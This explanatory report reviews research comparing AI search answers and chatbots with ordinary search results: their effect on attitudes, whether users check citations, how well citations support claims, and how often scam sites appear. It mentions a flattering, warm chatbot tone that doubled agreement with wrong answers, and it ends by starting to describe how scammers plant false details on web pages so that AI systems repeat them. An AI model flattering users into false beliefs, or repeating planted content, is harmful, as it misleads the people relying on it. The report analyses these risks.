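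Bean and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. The control group also included people who relied on their own knowledge, so the trial compared chatbots with people's usual methods more than with search engines.

### Summaries that take a side

Many searches have no single right answer. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested how AI summaries affect opinions on debated health issues. They showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on four topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms.

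The table shows the average shift towards the summary's position, compared with pages without a summary. Shifts are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's responses vary.

| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09, not significant | 0.21 |
| Support for related policies | 0.04, not significant | 0.23 |

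A shift of 0.25 would move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 60th percentile. Xu, Dash and colleagues base their conclusion that summaries changed attitudes, intentions and policy support on their main tests, which combined the two kinds of summary. When the two kinds were analyzed separately, summaries that stressed benefits clearly changed only attitudes. The difference between the two kinds was not statistically significant, so the results don't establish that warnings persuade people more than praise does.

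A summary's position on the page had a weaker effect than its presence. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened the shift in attitudes by 0.10 for benefits and 0.17 for harms, and only the figure for harms was significant on its own. The move made no detectable difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. An AI Overview's place above the links therefore explains only part of its influence.

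The control group read less text, and the experiment does not show that an ordinary search result with the same one-sided wording would have moved people less. Epstein and colleagues' study of answer boxes has the same limitation. The summaries had much smaller effects than those seen among voters who knew nothing about the candidates, which fits the idea that people are easiest to sway when they start with no opinion. People who knew less about an issue did shift further when the summary stressed benefits, but not when it stressed harms.

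General trust in AI also mattered. For several of the outcomes, people who trusted AI more moved further towards the summary's position.

### Experiments with newer systems

No published study appears to have repeated the car experiment with a current model that searches the web and cites its sources, so it is unknown whether people would still follow a wrong answer 27 times out of 27 if they could open a link beside it.

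The closest follow-up is *The Decision to Verify* (2026). Participants answered questions using fact-checking tools and a chatbot that the researchers had set to be right half of the time. Because everyone saw both right and wrong answers, this design can measure both over-reliance and under-reliance. But every participant had a chatbot's answer, so the study can't show whether they would have decided better with only a list of search results. The chatbot was also far less reliable than the systems people use now, and some participants may notice this and become more careful than they would be at home.

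Most studies that do include a search group leave the chatbot's answers unaltered, so they measure the average result rather than what happens when an answer is wrong. The largest is *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute. In a series of trials, 2,858 people rated how far they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of the topics with a chatbot or a search engine and rated the claims again. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell almost exactly as much with a chatbot as with a search engine, even when the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

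That result favours the effort view, since people learned as much from answers as from lists. It also fits the car experiment, where the two groups did about equally well on questions the model usually got right. *Search in Transition* (2026), a much smaller comparison of students preparing for English tests, found that students averaged 88% accuracy using only AI tools and 80% using only search engines. Students who combined the two reached 90% but took 35 minutes, compared with 24 for the AI group.

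*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes closer to separating format from content. In its experiment, people judged whether AI-generated answers were right, and some of the answers contained known errors. To check them, people had the full reference document, a tool that retrieved relevant passages from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages judged about as well as those with the full document, and faster. People with the explanations were also fast, but they relied on them too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long.

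The passages and the explanations drew on the same document, so the difference can't come from one group having worse sources. It may still come from mistakes in the explanations, because a model can misdescribe a document, while a passage reproduces its words. Like a list of search results, the passages quoted their source, but they all came from one document, so nobody had to decide which of several websites to believe.

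## Whether people check the answer against its sources

A wrong answer does little harm to a reader who checks it before acting. Nobody in the car experiment caught the tool's mistake, but that tool showed no sources. Most current systems show sources, so readers can check the answer against them.

### What people click on Google

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, from Pew Research Center, is based on the browsing of 900 US adults, who let researchers record it on their own devices in March 2025. They visited Google results pages 91,121 times, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview.

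| What people did next | Pages with an Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

About two-thirds of visits of either kind led to another Google search or to a site that wasn't on the page. The 1% figure is probably a slight undercount, because the researchers matched clicks only to the first three cited links. They also counted anyone who left the browser for five seconds as having ended the session, even if that person had only stopped to answer a text message.

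These figures show a correlation. Google shows Overviews more often for long queries and questions, and people who ask a question may leave sooner whatever is on the page. The data support this, since even without an Overview, the odds of ending the session were about 1.4 times as high for questions as for other searches.

The researchers therefore adjusted for each query's length and wording and for each person's habits. Searches with an Overview still had roughly half the odds of a click on a result as searches without one. The odds of the session ending were 1.6 to 1.8 times as high for most searches with an Overview, but only 1.2 to 1.3 times as high for questions. These adjustments can't account for what each person wanted to know. The researchers collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some people may not have seen the Overview recorded for their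 search.

### An experiment that hid the Overview

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, dealt with this problem by removing Overviews from some people's screens. They recruited 1,065 US adults who mainly used Google and Chrome, and had them use a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, chosen at random. For another 374, it deleted every Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. Over 95% of people in both groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

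The extension could detect when Google had produced an Overview even when it hid the Overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search in both groups. In the table, a click means a visit to an outside website through any unpaid link on the page, including links inside the Overview.

| | Overviews visible | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Google produced an Overview** | | |
| Clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
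| Searches without a click | 72% | 54% |
| **Google produced none** | | |
| Clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without a click | 50% | 47% |

The lower half of the table is a check on the method, since it covers pages the extension didn't change. The two groups behaved about the same on those pages, so the difference in the upper half is strong evidence that Overviews themselves reduce clicks by about 38%, and that the links inside them don't make up for the loss.

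The same numbers show how much comparing people did when they had only a list:

pages opened per search with a click = clicks per search / (1 − share of searches without a click)

Overviews made people less likely to open any page, but those who did open one opened about as many in total as before, roughly 1.3 pages with Overviews hidden (0.61 / 0.46) and 1.4 with them visible (0.38 / 0.28). Most of the lost clicks apparently came from searches in which people would have opened only one page. The top result lost the most, getting 0.23 clicks per search when the extension hid the Overview and 0.12 when the Overview appeared at the top of the page. This counts somewhat against the comparison view, although people can also compare the extracts in a list without opening anything.

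Almost all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Overviews lower down made no difference to clicks. But Google chooses the position, so it may put Overviews lower on searches where people would have clicked anyway.

Hiding Overviews added 0.28 clicks per search for people who felt comfortable with AI tools and 0.15 for everyone else. It made no difference to how people rated their experience. People with and without Overviews scored Google at 4.0 or 4.1 out of five for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. According to the effort view, Overviews save work, so people who lost them should have found searching harder. Perhaps the saving is too small to notice, or people who miss the absence of an Overview also miss the extra effort.

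Agarwal and Sen also sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode for every search. Many dropped out or installed other extensions to escape it. Those who stayed clicked nothing in 70% of their sessions, compared with 60% of all searches in the unchanged group, but they were presumably the people who liked AI Mode best.

### References in chatbots

There is much less evidence on chatbots. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates put questions to nine systems and judged whether the answers were accurate. Although this task should have encouraged checking, the highest rates of hovering over references and clicking them were only about 22% and 12%, both on ChatGPT. Average satisfaction was above four out of five for most systems.

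The paper's main text doesn't define these percentages. The 12% could mean that students clicked a reference in about one answer out of eight, which is very little checking, or that they clicked 12% of all references, which is a fair amount, about one per answer, since ChatGPT gave nine or ten each time. The students may also have known some answers already, since one question was why leaves change colour in the fall.

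Ouyang and Narechania also scored 1,517 references from the nine systems for qualities such as accuracy, authority and timeliness. ChatGPT's references averaged 15.48 out of 20, and those from Hunyuan-TurboS, a Chinese model, averaged 11.65. Students seldom opened references, even on systems that gave poor ones. The study had only 12 students, however, so the differences between systems mean little.

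### What a missing click means

Clicks on sources don't reliably show whether someone checked an answer or trusted it too much. Someone who looks up a film's release date and reads it in the Overview has no reason to go further. Another reader may leave because they don't believe the answer and would rather ask a friend. A traveller who sees the same refund number in an Overview and in the extract from the airline's own site has checked it without clicking. And a person who does open a citation may be looking for the airline's refund form rather than checking the answer.

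In the experiment with hidden Overviews, people clicked nothing in 72% of searches when the Overview was visible and in 54% when it was hidden. About three-quarters of the no-click searches with a visible Overview would therefore probably have ended without a click even if it had been hidden.

Low click rates are a problem only if people fail to check the answers that need it. A reader who chooses well would satisfy:

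P(checks | answer wrong) > P(checks | answer right)

Suppose two readers each get 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and each checks 10. One picks answers at random and finds one error on average, while the other picks answers that look doubtful and finds six. Both have a click rate of 10%, so the rate alone doesn't show which reader is more careful. Neither of the Google studies recorded whether the answers were right.

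### Who checks, and which answers

*The Decision to Verify* comes closest to comparing these two probabilities. Its 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. One question was which animals, apart from primates, were first to recognise themselves in a mirror; the right answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants. All the answers had working links to sources, and a button below them opened a Google search without an AI summary. Participants could also use any other site or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

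Participants checked far more often than Pew's panel did. On a typical question, about 55% visited at least one website other than a chatbot or AI summary. But they had installed tracking software for a study about search, had a search button in front of them and earned a small bonus for answering. Their rate of checking is therefore weak evidence of how often people check at home, and the pattern of their checking is more informative.

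Most people either checked every answer or checked none. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites on all six questions, 63 on none, and the other 54 on some. There was no detectable difference between how often people looked up the chatbot's right answers and its wrong ones.

This counts against the effort view, which depends on readers choosing the right answers to check. In comments afterwards, 115 participants said they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong, which doesn't fit well with how uniformly most of them behaved. However, the researchers had edited the right and wrong answers to look alike, so participants had little reason for suspicion. All six questions were also equally unimportant, and someone who doesn't check an answer about elephants may still check one about medicines.

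Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of who checked. In the paper's statistical model, a typical participant with average trust had about a 61% chance of visiting an ordinary website on a question, compared with about 9% for one whose trust was one standard deviation higher. The paper treats trust as an attitude people brought to the task, but the researchers measured it afterwards. People who checked would have discovered that the chatbot was often wrong, so low trust may have been a result of checking as well as a cause of it.

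When people did check, they usually ran a new search rather than following the chatbot's own links, which accounted for only 1% of the ordinary pages they visited. Counting clicks on citations, as in Pew's 1%, therefore misses some checking, though probably not much on Google. If people often checked Overviews by searching again, those who could see Overviews should have searched more than those who couldn't, but Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference.

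Checking also didn't seem to help, since people who visited more ordinary websites were not detectably more or less likely to choose the right answer. One reason is that the researchers took each wrong answer from the most common mistake in search results. A person who searched would often have found the same mistake again, as the shared-web view predicts. People may also have opened more pages when they were stuck, which would hide any benefit.

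People who visited other AI tools more often were more accurate. But individuals were no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than usual, so the tools may not have caused the difference.

Being suspicious of chatbots in general did not make up for poor checking. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. People who knew technical terms such as "hallucination" found the right answer more often when the chatbot was wrong, even though they did not check significantly more often.

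The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone. About half the participants got a warm version that called each question "amazing", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The warm tone didn't change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. The effect was significant only for wrong answers, a point stressed in the paper, but the estimate for right answers was nearly as large, at 1.9 times the odds, and only just missed significance. A warm tone may therefore make people more likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm tone didn't significantly reduce how often people found the right answer, possibly because some of those who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong option.

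### Whether checking exposes the error

Checking worked better in an experiment where the web mostly had the right answer. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 US adults rated the accuracy of nine AI answers to everyday questions: three true, three with a small invention and three with a large one. For example, the true answer to what happens if you swallow gum was that it passes through the body. The version with a small invention added that gum can often block the intestines, and the one with a large invention described gum wrapping around the organs and causing uncontrollable laughter.

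One group saw only the answers. A second also saw Google's top three results for each question, and a third had to run their own search. The table from Nahar and colleagues gives average ratings on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

| Answer | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Small invention | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
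| Large invention | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated true answers only 0.32 points above answers with a small made-up detail. The gap roughly doubled to 0.62 when people were given search results, and reached 0.74 when they searched for themselves. Search results helped people tell the two apart, but answers with a made-up detail still scored above the middle of the scale, so readers may well believe them and act on them.

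About nine in ten sets of search results contained at least one correct answer, whether the researchers or the participants ran the search. That probably explains much of the contrast with *The Decision to Verify*, which used questions on which web pages disagree. The two experiments also differed in who checked, because Nahar's third group had to search. The result therefore shows what a search can do for people who would not normally run one.

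Searching for themselves also made people more confident in their ratings of true answers, but not significantly more confident in their ratings of small fabrications. Both groups with search results rated the AI about 0.2 points lower overall than the group without them. A company that makes its AI's mistakes easier to find may therefore make users like the product less.

### Whether the cited page supports the answer

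Opening a citation is the quickest way to check an answer, but it works only if the cited page contains the evidence. In an early audit described in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines*, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to four AI search engines. About half of the statements in the answers had no supporting citation, and only about three-quarters of the citations supported the statements they were attached to.

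Later audits found similar problems. Venkit and colleagues found that citations supported their statements about 40% to 80% of the time, depending on the system, according to *AI-generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that AI search tools invented some links and cited copies of news articles instead of the originals. A reader who opens a copy may find the right text but learn little about who first published it.

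A system can also become more accurate while its citations get worse. In Oumi's audit, 85% of AI Overviews were correct with the model Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder. Yet TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports that the cited sources did not support 37% of the correct Overviews with Gemini 2, and a larger share with Gemini 3. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most-cited sources.

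Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found a problem with only about 11% of the claims in AI Overviews. Oumi used unusually difficult questions, which may account for much of the difference. The two audits also counted different things, since Xu and colleagues judged single claims and Oumi judged whole answers. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of lacking support, the chance that an answer with n claims contained at least one such claim would be:

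1 − 0.89ⁿ

For four claims, this is 37%. Real errors aren't independent, and Oumi may have applied a different standard, but the example shows how a modest share of faulty claims can make a large share of answers look faulty.

Poor citations can mislead even careful readers. If an Overview gives the correct refund number but links to a page that doesn't mention it, a traveller who checks may reject the number. Someone who often has this experience may stop opening citations, and loses little by stopping. People who never open citations may still trust an answer more because it has them, since links raised trust about equally in Li and Aral's experiment whether or not one of them was bad.

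A citation can also support a false answer. Suppose the commercial directory lists a scammer's number as Aldermere's, and an AI system copies it and links to the directory. The traveller who opens the link will find the same number, and an auditor would mark the citation as accurate, because audits like these measure whether a system reports its sources faithfully. To find out whether the number is genuine, the traveller has to check elsewhere, ideally on the airline's own website.

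### What people learn without opening the pages

People who read only the summary may also learn less. Melumad and Yun tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants (abstract reprinted in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). They argue that people learn partly by finding sources and piecing them together, so a ready-made summary leaves them with shallower knowledge even when the main facts are the same.

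*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imaginary friend. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and less original.

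The second experiment is the most useful for comparing formats. Its 1,979 participants could type only one query, and they all got the same information regardless of what they typed. Some received it as linked websites and others as a ChatGPT-style summary. Earlier comparisons of trust and decisions rarely kept the information the same. The same pattern appeared here, so better pages can't explain the advantage of the web links. A third experiment also kept the company the same by comparing ordinary Google results with AI Overviews on how to live more healthily.

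Melumad and Yun also had 1,501 other people rate some of the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. These raters found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

These results support the comparison view's claim that readers lose something when software combines the sources for them. But the main measures were what people said they had learned and how well they wrote, and advice about vegetables can be original without being correct. In the AI Security Institute's trials, which tested beliefs about particular facts, people learned as much from chatbots as from search engines. Participants in Melumad and Yun's experiments also earned nothing extra for good advice, so those with a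 summary had little reason to keep reading.

Leogrande, in *The Impact of Large Language Models vs Web Searches on Learning*, reports an experiment in which a version of ChatGPT supplied live web links with its answers. Participants showed little interest in opening the links once they had read the summary, and even with the links available, they learned less than people who used Google. Skipping the links may be a reasonable way to save time when planting a garden, but a traveller who does the same with a refund number hasn't checked it against its source.

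## Whether answers lead to more dangerous sites than lists do

People who rarely check an answer depend on the system to keep dangerous sites out of it. Some of these sites steal passwords or card details, some install harmful software, and some take payment for goods that never arrive. Their cost to the average searcher is:

expected loss = P(dangerous site shown) × P(acts | shown) × average loss

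The first two factors match those in the earlier formula for a false phone number. The third is how much a person loses by acting on what the site says. If one search in 100 shows a fake shop, one in ten of the people who see it pay, and each loses $500, the expected loss is 50 cents per search. Doubling any factor doubles the loss, so a study of one factor can show which format is more dangerous only if the other two are about the same for both.

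Nearly all the research measures the first factor. Answers should do better than lists on this factor if the effort view is right, while the shared-web view implies that filtering matters more than format.

### Flagged domains in everyday searches

Zhang and colleagues made the largest comparison. They put 55,936 queries to six AI search systems and to ordinary Google and Bing, keeping only the first page of Google and Bing results. About 13,000 of the queries were topics trending on Google or X in July and August 2025. Another 40,500 were questions that Google suggested for those topics, and the rest were controversial questions from Quora.

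The researchers then looked up every domain in VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from 97 security companies. They counted a domain as dangerous if at least two companies flagged it.

| System | Share of its domains that were flagged | Flagged domains per affected response |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.23% | 1.02 |
| Google's AI Mode | 0.25% | 1.07 |
| Gemini | 0.26% | 1.56 |
| ChatGPT | 0.32% | 1.01 |
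| Copilot Search | 0.34% | 1.03 |
| Grok | 0.34% | 1.11 |
| Google, ordinary results | 0.23% | 1.05 |
| Bing, ordinary results | 0.42% | 1.33 |

Zhang and colleagues label the last column as an average per response, but its figures must cover only responses with at least one flagged domain. Fewer than one domain in 200 was dangerous, so an average over all responses would be far below one.

The AI systems all fall between Google and Bing, and Perplexity matches Google. Google and Bing differ from each other more than any AI system differs from Google, which fits the shared-web view.

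The exact shares are less certain than they look. Requiring only one flag would have classed 4,414 domains as dangerous, and requiring three would have classed 273. For the two-flag rule, the main text gives 439 and an appendix gives 646, with no explanation of the difference. The comparison between the eight systems is probably more reliable than the shares, because the same rule applied to all of them.

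### From a share of domains to a risk per question

A person who searches sees one response, and a response with more links has more chances to include a bad one. If a response names n domains, and each has an independent chance q of being dangerous, then:

P(at least one dangerous domain) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The AI systems averaged 4.3 links to 3.4 different domains per response, while the ordinary search engines averaged 10.3 links to 7.3 domains. Given these averages and the shares in the table, a dangerous domain would appear in about 1.7% of Google's results pages, 3.0% of Bing's, and 0.8% to 1.2% of AI answers.

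Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI systems are no safer than search engines, even though they cite fewer sources. But if AI systems show fewer links and a similar share of them lead to dangerous domains, an AI user would see a dangerous domain in perhaps half as many searches as a search engine user.

The percentages are rough because the published shares appear to count each domain once, however often a system cited it. Harmless sites such as Wikipedia are cited repeatedly, so the share of links that were dangerous is probably lower than the share of domains that were.

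Other figures in the paper imply that at most about 2.3% of the roughly 447,000 responses contained a flagged domain. The most common flagged domain appeared 137 times, and the top tenth of flagged domains, about 44 of them, made up 59% of all appearances. Even if all 44 had appeared 137 times, flagged domains would have appeared about 10,200 times in total. The real share of responses is probably well below 2.3%.

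Systems also varied widely around the average of 4.3 links. Copilot gave just over a million citations, or about 18 per query, while Grok gave about one per query, although these totals may count some links more than once. A Copilot user may therefore have seen as many dangerous links as a Google user. An answer with no links can't send anyone to a dangerous site with a click, but its text could include a scammer's phone number, which a check of domains would miss.

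Trending topics are also a poor guide to the searches that scammers care about. Few people looking up an actor are about to pay anyone, but a traveller who wants a refund expects to give bank details to a stranger. More than half of the queries that returned flagged domains were about entertainment, society, finance or sport, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that even innocuous topics carry some danger. That share doesn't show that these topics are especially risky, because entertainment, society and sport made up 63% of all the queries.

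The systems often drew on the same dangerous sites. For each pair of systems that returned flagged domains for the same query, the researchers divided the number of flagged domains both returned by the number at least one returned. This ratio averaged above 0.5 for 85% of the pairs. The shared-web view would predict such an overlap.

However, the systems often failed on different questions. When at least one of two systems returned a flagged domain for a query, both did so less than 40% of the time. Two people who ask the same question on different systems may therefore face different risks, even though the same bad pages are available to both systems.

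### Searches built around malicious sites

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, based their questions on malicious sites. They collected about 24,000 web addresses from three databases of reported threats, discarded those that were dead or unsuitable, checked the rest by hand and sampled 100. The model GPT-4o then picked five keywords from each site's title, headings and description, and turned them into a question. The keywords for one cryptocurrency wallet were "MetaMask, crypto wallet, blockchain apps, gateway, recovery mode".

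The researchers ran these queries on seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot and Grok. A malicious link appeared somewhere in 47% of responses, and 34% of responses cited one in the answer itself.

These rates don't describe everyday searches, because every query had a malicious page to match it. For an ordinary question, roughly:

P(shown) = P(matching malicious page exists) × P(shown | it exists)

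The experiment estimates only the second term on the right. If a matching malicious page existed for one ordinary search in 100, a 34% rate would mean that about one answer in 300 cited such a page.

Luo and colleagues argue that their queries were fairly typical. Of the 500 keywords, 92.8% had enough searches to register in Google Trends, and volunteers rated the questions an average of 4.49 out of five for naturalness. But "gateway" can be a popular search term even if almost nobody searches for it together with the other four keywords, and a question can sound natural even if few people ask it.

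The experiment is more useful for showing how systems handle malicious pages they have found. ChatGPT retrieved about three malicious links per keyword query, more than most of the others, but put only 13.2% of them in the answer and the rest in a separate list of sources that users had to open. Perplexity's paid version put 70.7% of its malicious links in the answer. Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, put 67.6% there but attached a warning to most of them.

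ChatGPT's low figure supports the effort view's claim that a system can screen sources for its readers. The gap between ChatGPT and Perplexity supports the shared-web view, because the two systems used the same format but filtered sources differently.

The wording of a query also affected the results. When queries were full questions instead of keyword lists, the number of ChatGPT responses without any malicious link rose from 39 to 60 out of 100. Most of the other systems also improved, but Doubao and another Chinese assistant, Kimi, cited more malicious links without a warning. Both refused some queries containing words such as "gambling" but answered when the same words appeared in a polite question.

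### The comparison with Google and Bing

To compare the AI systems with ordinary search, Luo and colleagues built 40 new queries in the same way, from data gathered between January and May 2025. They ran the queries on the seven AI systems and on Google and Bing with safe search switched on. Both search engines returned malicious links for more of the queries than any AI system did. Five raters also scored how well the harmless links met the searcher's need. Average scores ranged from 4.53 to 4.98 out of five for the AI systems and from 3.64 to 4.48 for the search engines.

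The published results clearly favour the AI systems, and Luo and colleagues write in their abstract that these systems "outperform in both utility and safety". Yet Zhang and colleagues cite the same work for the opposite conclusion, that more malicious sources appear in AI search than in traditional search. Zifan Peng is an author of both papers. Zhang and colleagues cite a version first posted in February 2025, before the data for the comparison were complete, which may explain the contradiction.

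But those results don't show that AI search was safer to begin with. Before making the comparison, Luo and colleagues had emailed the AI companies about malicious links, and the companies had started to deal with them. In their conference slides, the researchers describe the AI systems as safer than ordinary search after those emails. Their paper mentions no similar reports to the teams behind the ordinary search engines.

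The method of counting also favoured AI answers. The researchers counted queries that returned at least one malicious link, and a results page had more chances to include one because it held about 18 links, judging by the link totals, compared with only five in an AI answer. They also left out the AI systems' separate source lists, where ChatGPT had put most of its malicious links in the earlier experiment.

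Results pages could be much more likely than AI answers to contain a malicious link simply because they have more links. Of the 280 AI answers in the comparison, 46 cited malicious links without a warning. Those 46 seem to have contained 83 malicious links, about 6% of all the links in the AI answers. If 6% of the links in both formats were malicious and spread at random, about 27% of AI answers and 67% of results pages would contain at least one.

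Both comparisons suggest that a typical AI answer shows fewer dangerous links than a page of search results, but neither shows that an individual link in an answer is much safer than one in a list.

### Shopping questions and security companies' figures

Shopping is closer to the traveller's situation, because the person asking intends to pay someone. In September 2026, the brand-protection company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, from small labels to well-known names such as Birkenstock. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

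Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that about 9% of 6,795 answers included a risky shop. Of those answers, 57% recommended the shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. Roughly one answer in 20 therefore recommended a risky shop (57% of 9% is about 5%).

Questions about regional shops and international delivery led to risky sites most often, in 16% of answers. The systems sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity called one unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. Risky sites appeared about twice as often for small brands as for well-known ones.

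Podqi counted shops that impersonated brands, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains as "risky", so the label covered more than active scams. An abandoned domain may do no harm today, but a scammer could buy it later and keep its place in the answers. The concern is realistic, since Landymore notes that the scam-checking service Ask Silver caught ChatGPT recommending copies of defunct brands' websites. Even so, the 9% does not measure the share of answers that would have cost a shopper money that day.

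Podqi's rate is much higher than any in the larger study by Zhang and colleagues, partly because it counts answers instead of domains. If each answer had named five shops, a rate of 9% would mean that about 2% of the shops were risky. That is still more than five times the flagged share for any AI system in that study. Podqi's broader definition of risk probably explains some of the remaining gap. Its questions were all about shopping, which probably explains more.

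Podqi ran its questions in two rounds, and the share of answers with a risky site fell quickly between them, from 12% to 7%, according to Antipov. Google and OpenAI said they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its results in independent tests but accepted that no system is perfectly accurate.

Two security companies have published warnings with less detail. ESET's *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026) describes 30 days of monitoring ChatGPT's results, which turned up links to fake shops, cryptocurrency scams, imitation login pages and malicious code. These examples show that such links reach users, but not how often.

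Norton (2026) announced a 54% rise over 90 days in malicious content that reached customers of its parent company, Gen, through AI chatbots. The rise could come from more dangerous answers or simply from more questions:

malicious items reaching customers = questions asked × malicious items per question

If customers asked 54% more questions, the total would rise by 54% even if each answer were as safe as before. A percentage rise also doesn't show the starting level, which may have been tiny.

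All three companies sell protection: Podqi works for brands that want fakes removed, ESET sells security software, and Norton published its figure when announcing a product that guards against risky AI links. Their commercial interest doesn't make the findings false, and Podqi did publish a fall that does little to help its business. The bigger weakness is that none of the three findings includes a matching figure for a ranked list. A Google search for the same 151 brands might have shown the same fake shops, or fewer or more of them.

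| Evidence | What it counted | Factor in the expected loss | Compared with a ranked list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Flagged domains among those cited | First, but per domain | Yes, Google and Bing |
| Luo and colleagues, 100 sites | Responses with a malicious link | First, if a matching malicious page exists | No |
| Luo and colleagues, 40 queries | Queries that returned a malicious link | First, if a matching malicious page exists | Yes, Google and Bing |
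| Podqi, in Landymore | Answers with a risky shop | First, for shopping questions | No |
| ESET | Kinds of dangerous site | First, but without a rate | No |
| Norton | Rise in malicious content reaching customers | First, mixed with growth in use | No |

### How often people follow a dangerous link

None of these studies measured the second factor, how often people follow a scam link from an answer compared with a list. Podqi used prepared questions, and Antipov points out that its results don't show how many people followed the links or lost money. A manager at ESET suggested that people may question a site less when a tool they trust has recommended it. The comparison view predicts this, but the company's monitoring recorded links and not what people did with them.

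It is possible to work out how large the difference in behaviour would have to be. If the average loss is the same in both formats, answers are more dangerous when:

P(acts | shown in answer) / P(acts | shown in list) > P(shown in list) / P(shown in answer)

The rate of dangerous sites per question was roughly 1.7% for Google's results and 0.8% to 1.2% for AI answers. AI answers would therefore be more dangerous if people were more than about 1.4 to 2.1 times as likely to act on a dangerous site in an answer as on one in a list of search results.

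That difference could arise even if people trust AI answers no more than search results. An average AI answer links to 3.4 sites and an average results page links to 7.3, so someone who opens one site at random is 2.1 times as likely to pick any given site from the answer. This cancels the benefit of seeing fewer links.

However, people who read answers often don't open any websites. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, showing AI Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by about 38%. If dangerous sites lost clicks at the same rate as others, Overviews would protect people by keeping them on Google. But shoppers have to open a shop's site to buy something, so this protection is probably weakest in searches where people spend money.

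People also don't choose links at random. A fake shop in ninth place on a results page will get few visitors, and the real shop may be a few lines above it. An answer that names the fake shop as the official one gives the shopper a reason to choose it. In the car experiment, all 27 people who received a wrong answer followed it, but they had no links to open and nothing to lose.

Researchers could test this directly by placing a harmless imitation shop beside the same genuine shops in both an AI-written answer and a list of search results, then counting how many people try to pay it in each case. They would need to stop each purchase before any money moved and explain the deception afterwards.

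A person who lets software make a purchase loses the last chance to become suspicious, and some models are poor replacements for the person's judgement. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test in which nine AI models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs. Claude Opus never bought it, so the choice of model made a large difference. The test doesn't show how often people would be fooled, because they may notice things that a model misses or fall for things that it doesn't.

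Researchers have studied the size of the loss even less. A VirusTotal flag counts a nuisance page the same as a fake bank, and Luo and colleagues include spam in their harmful content. About half of the 83 malicious links in their test of detection tools led to something other than phishing (the theft of passwords or other details through imitation sites). A spam page may waste a minute, while a fake shop may take the price of a jacket and the buyer's card number. In a much costlier case in November 2024, a software developer ran code from ChatGPT's search tool that sent the private key for a cryptocurrency wallet to a fake site, and thieves took about $2,500 within half an hour.

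## How scammers get false details into an answer

Scammers can get a false phone number into an AI system's answers without breaking into the system. They can put the number on web pages that the system is likely to fetch, and the system may then repeat it. Pages, posts and files used this way are called planted content. Planting makes a search more likely to show someone a dangerous detail, and the way an answer presents that detail may also make the person more likely to act on it.

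### How a planted number loses its warning signs

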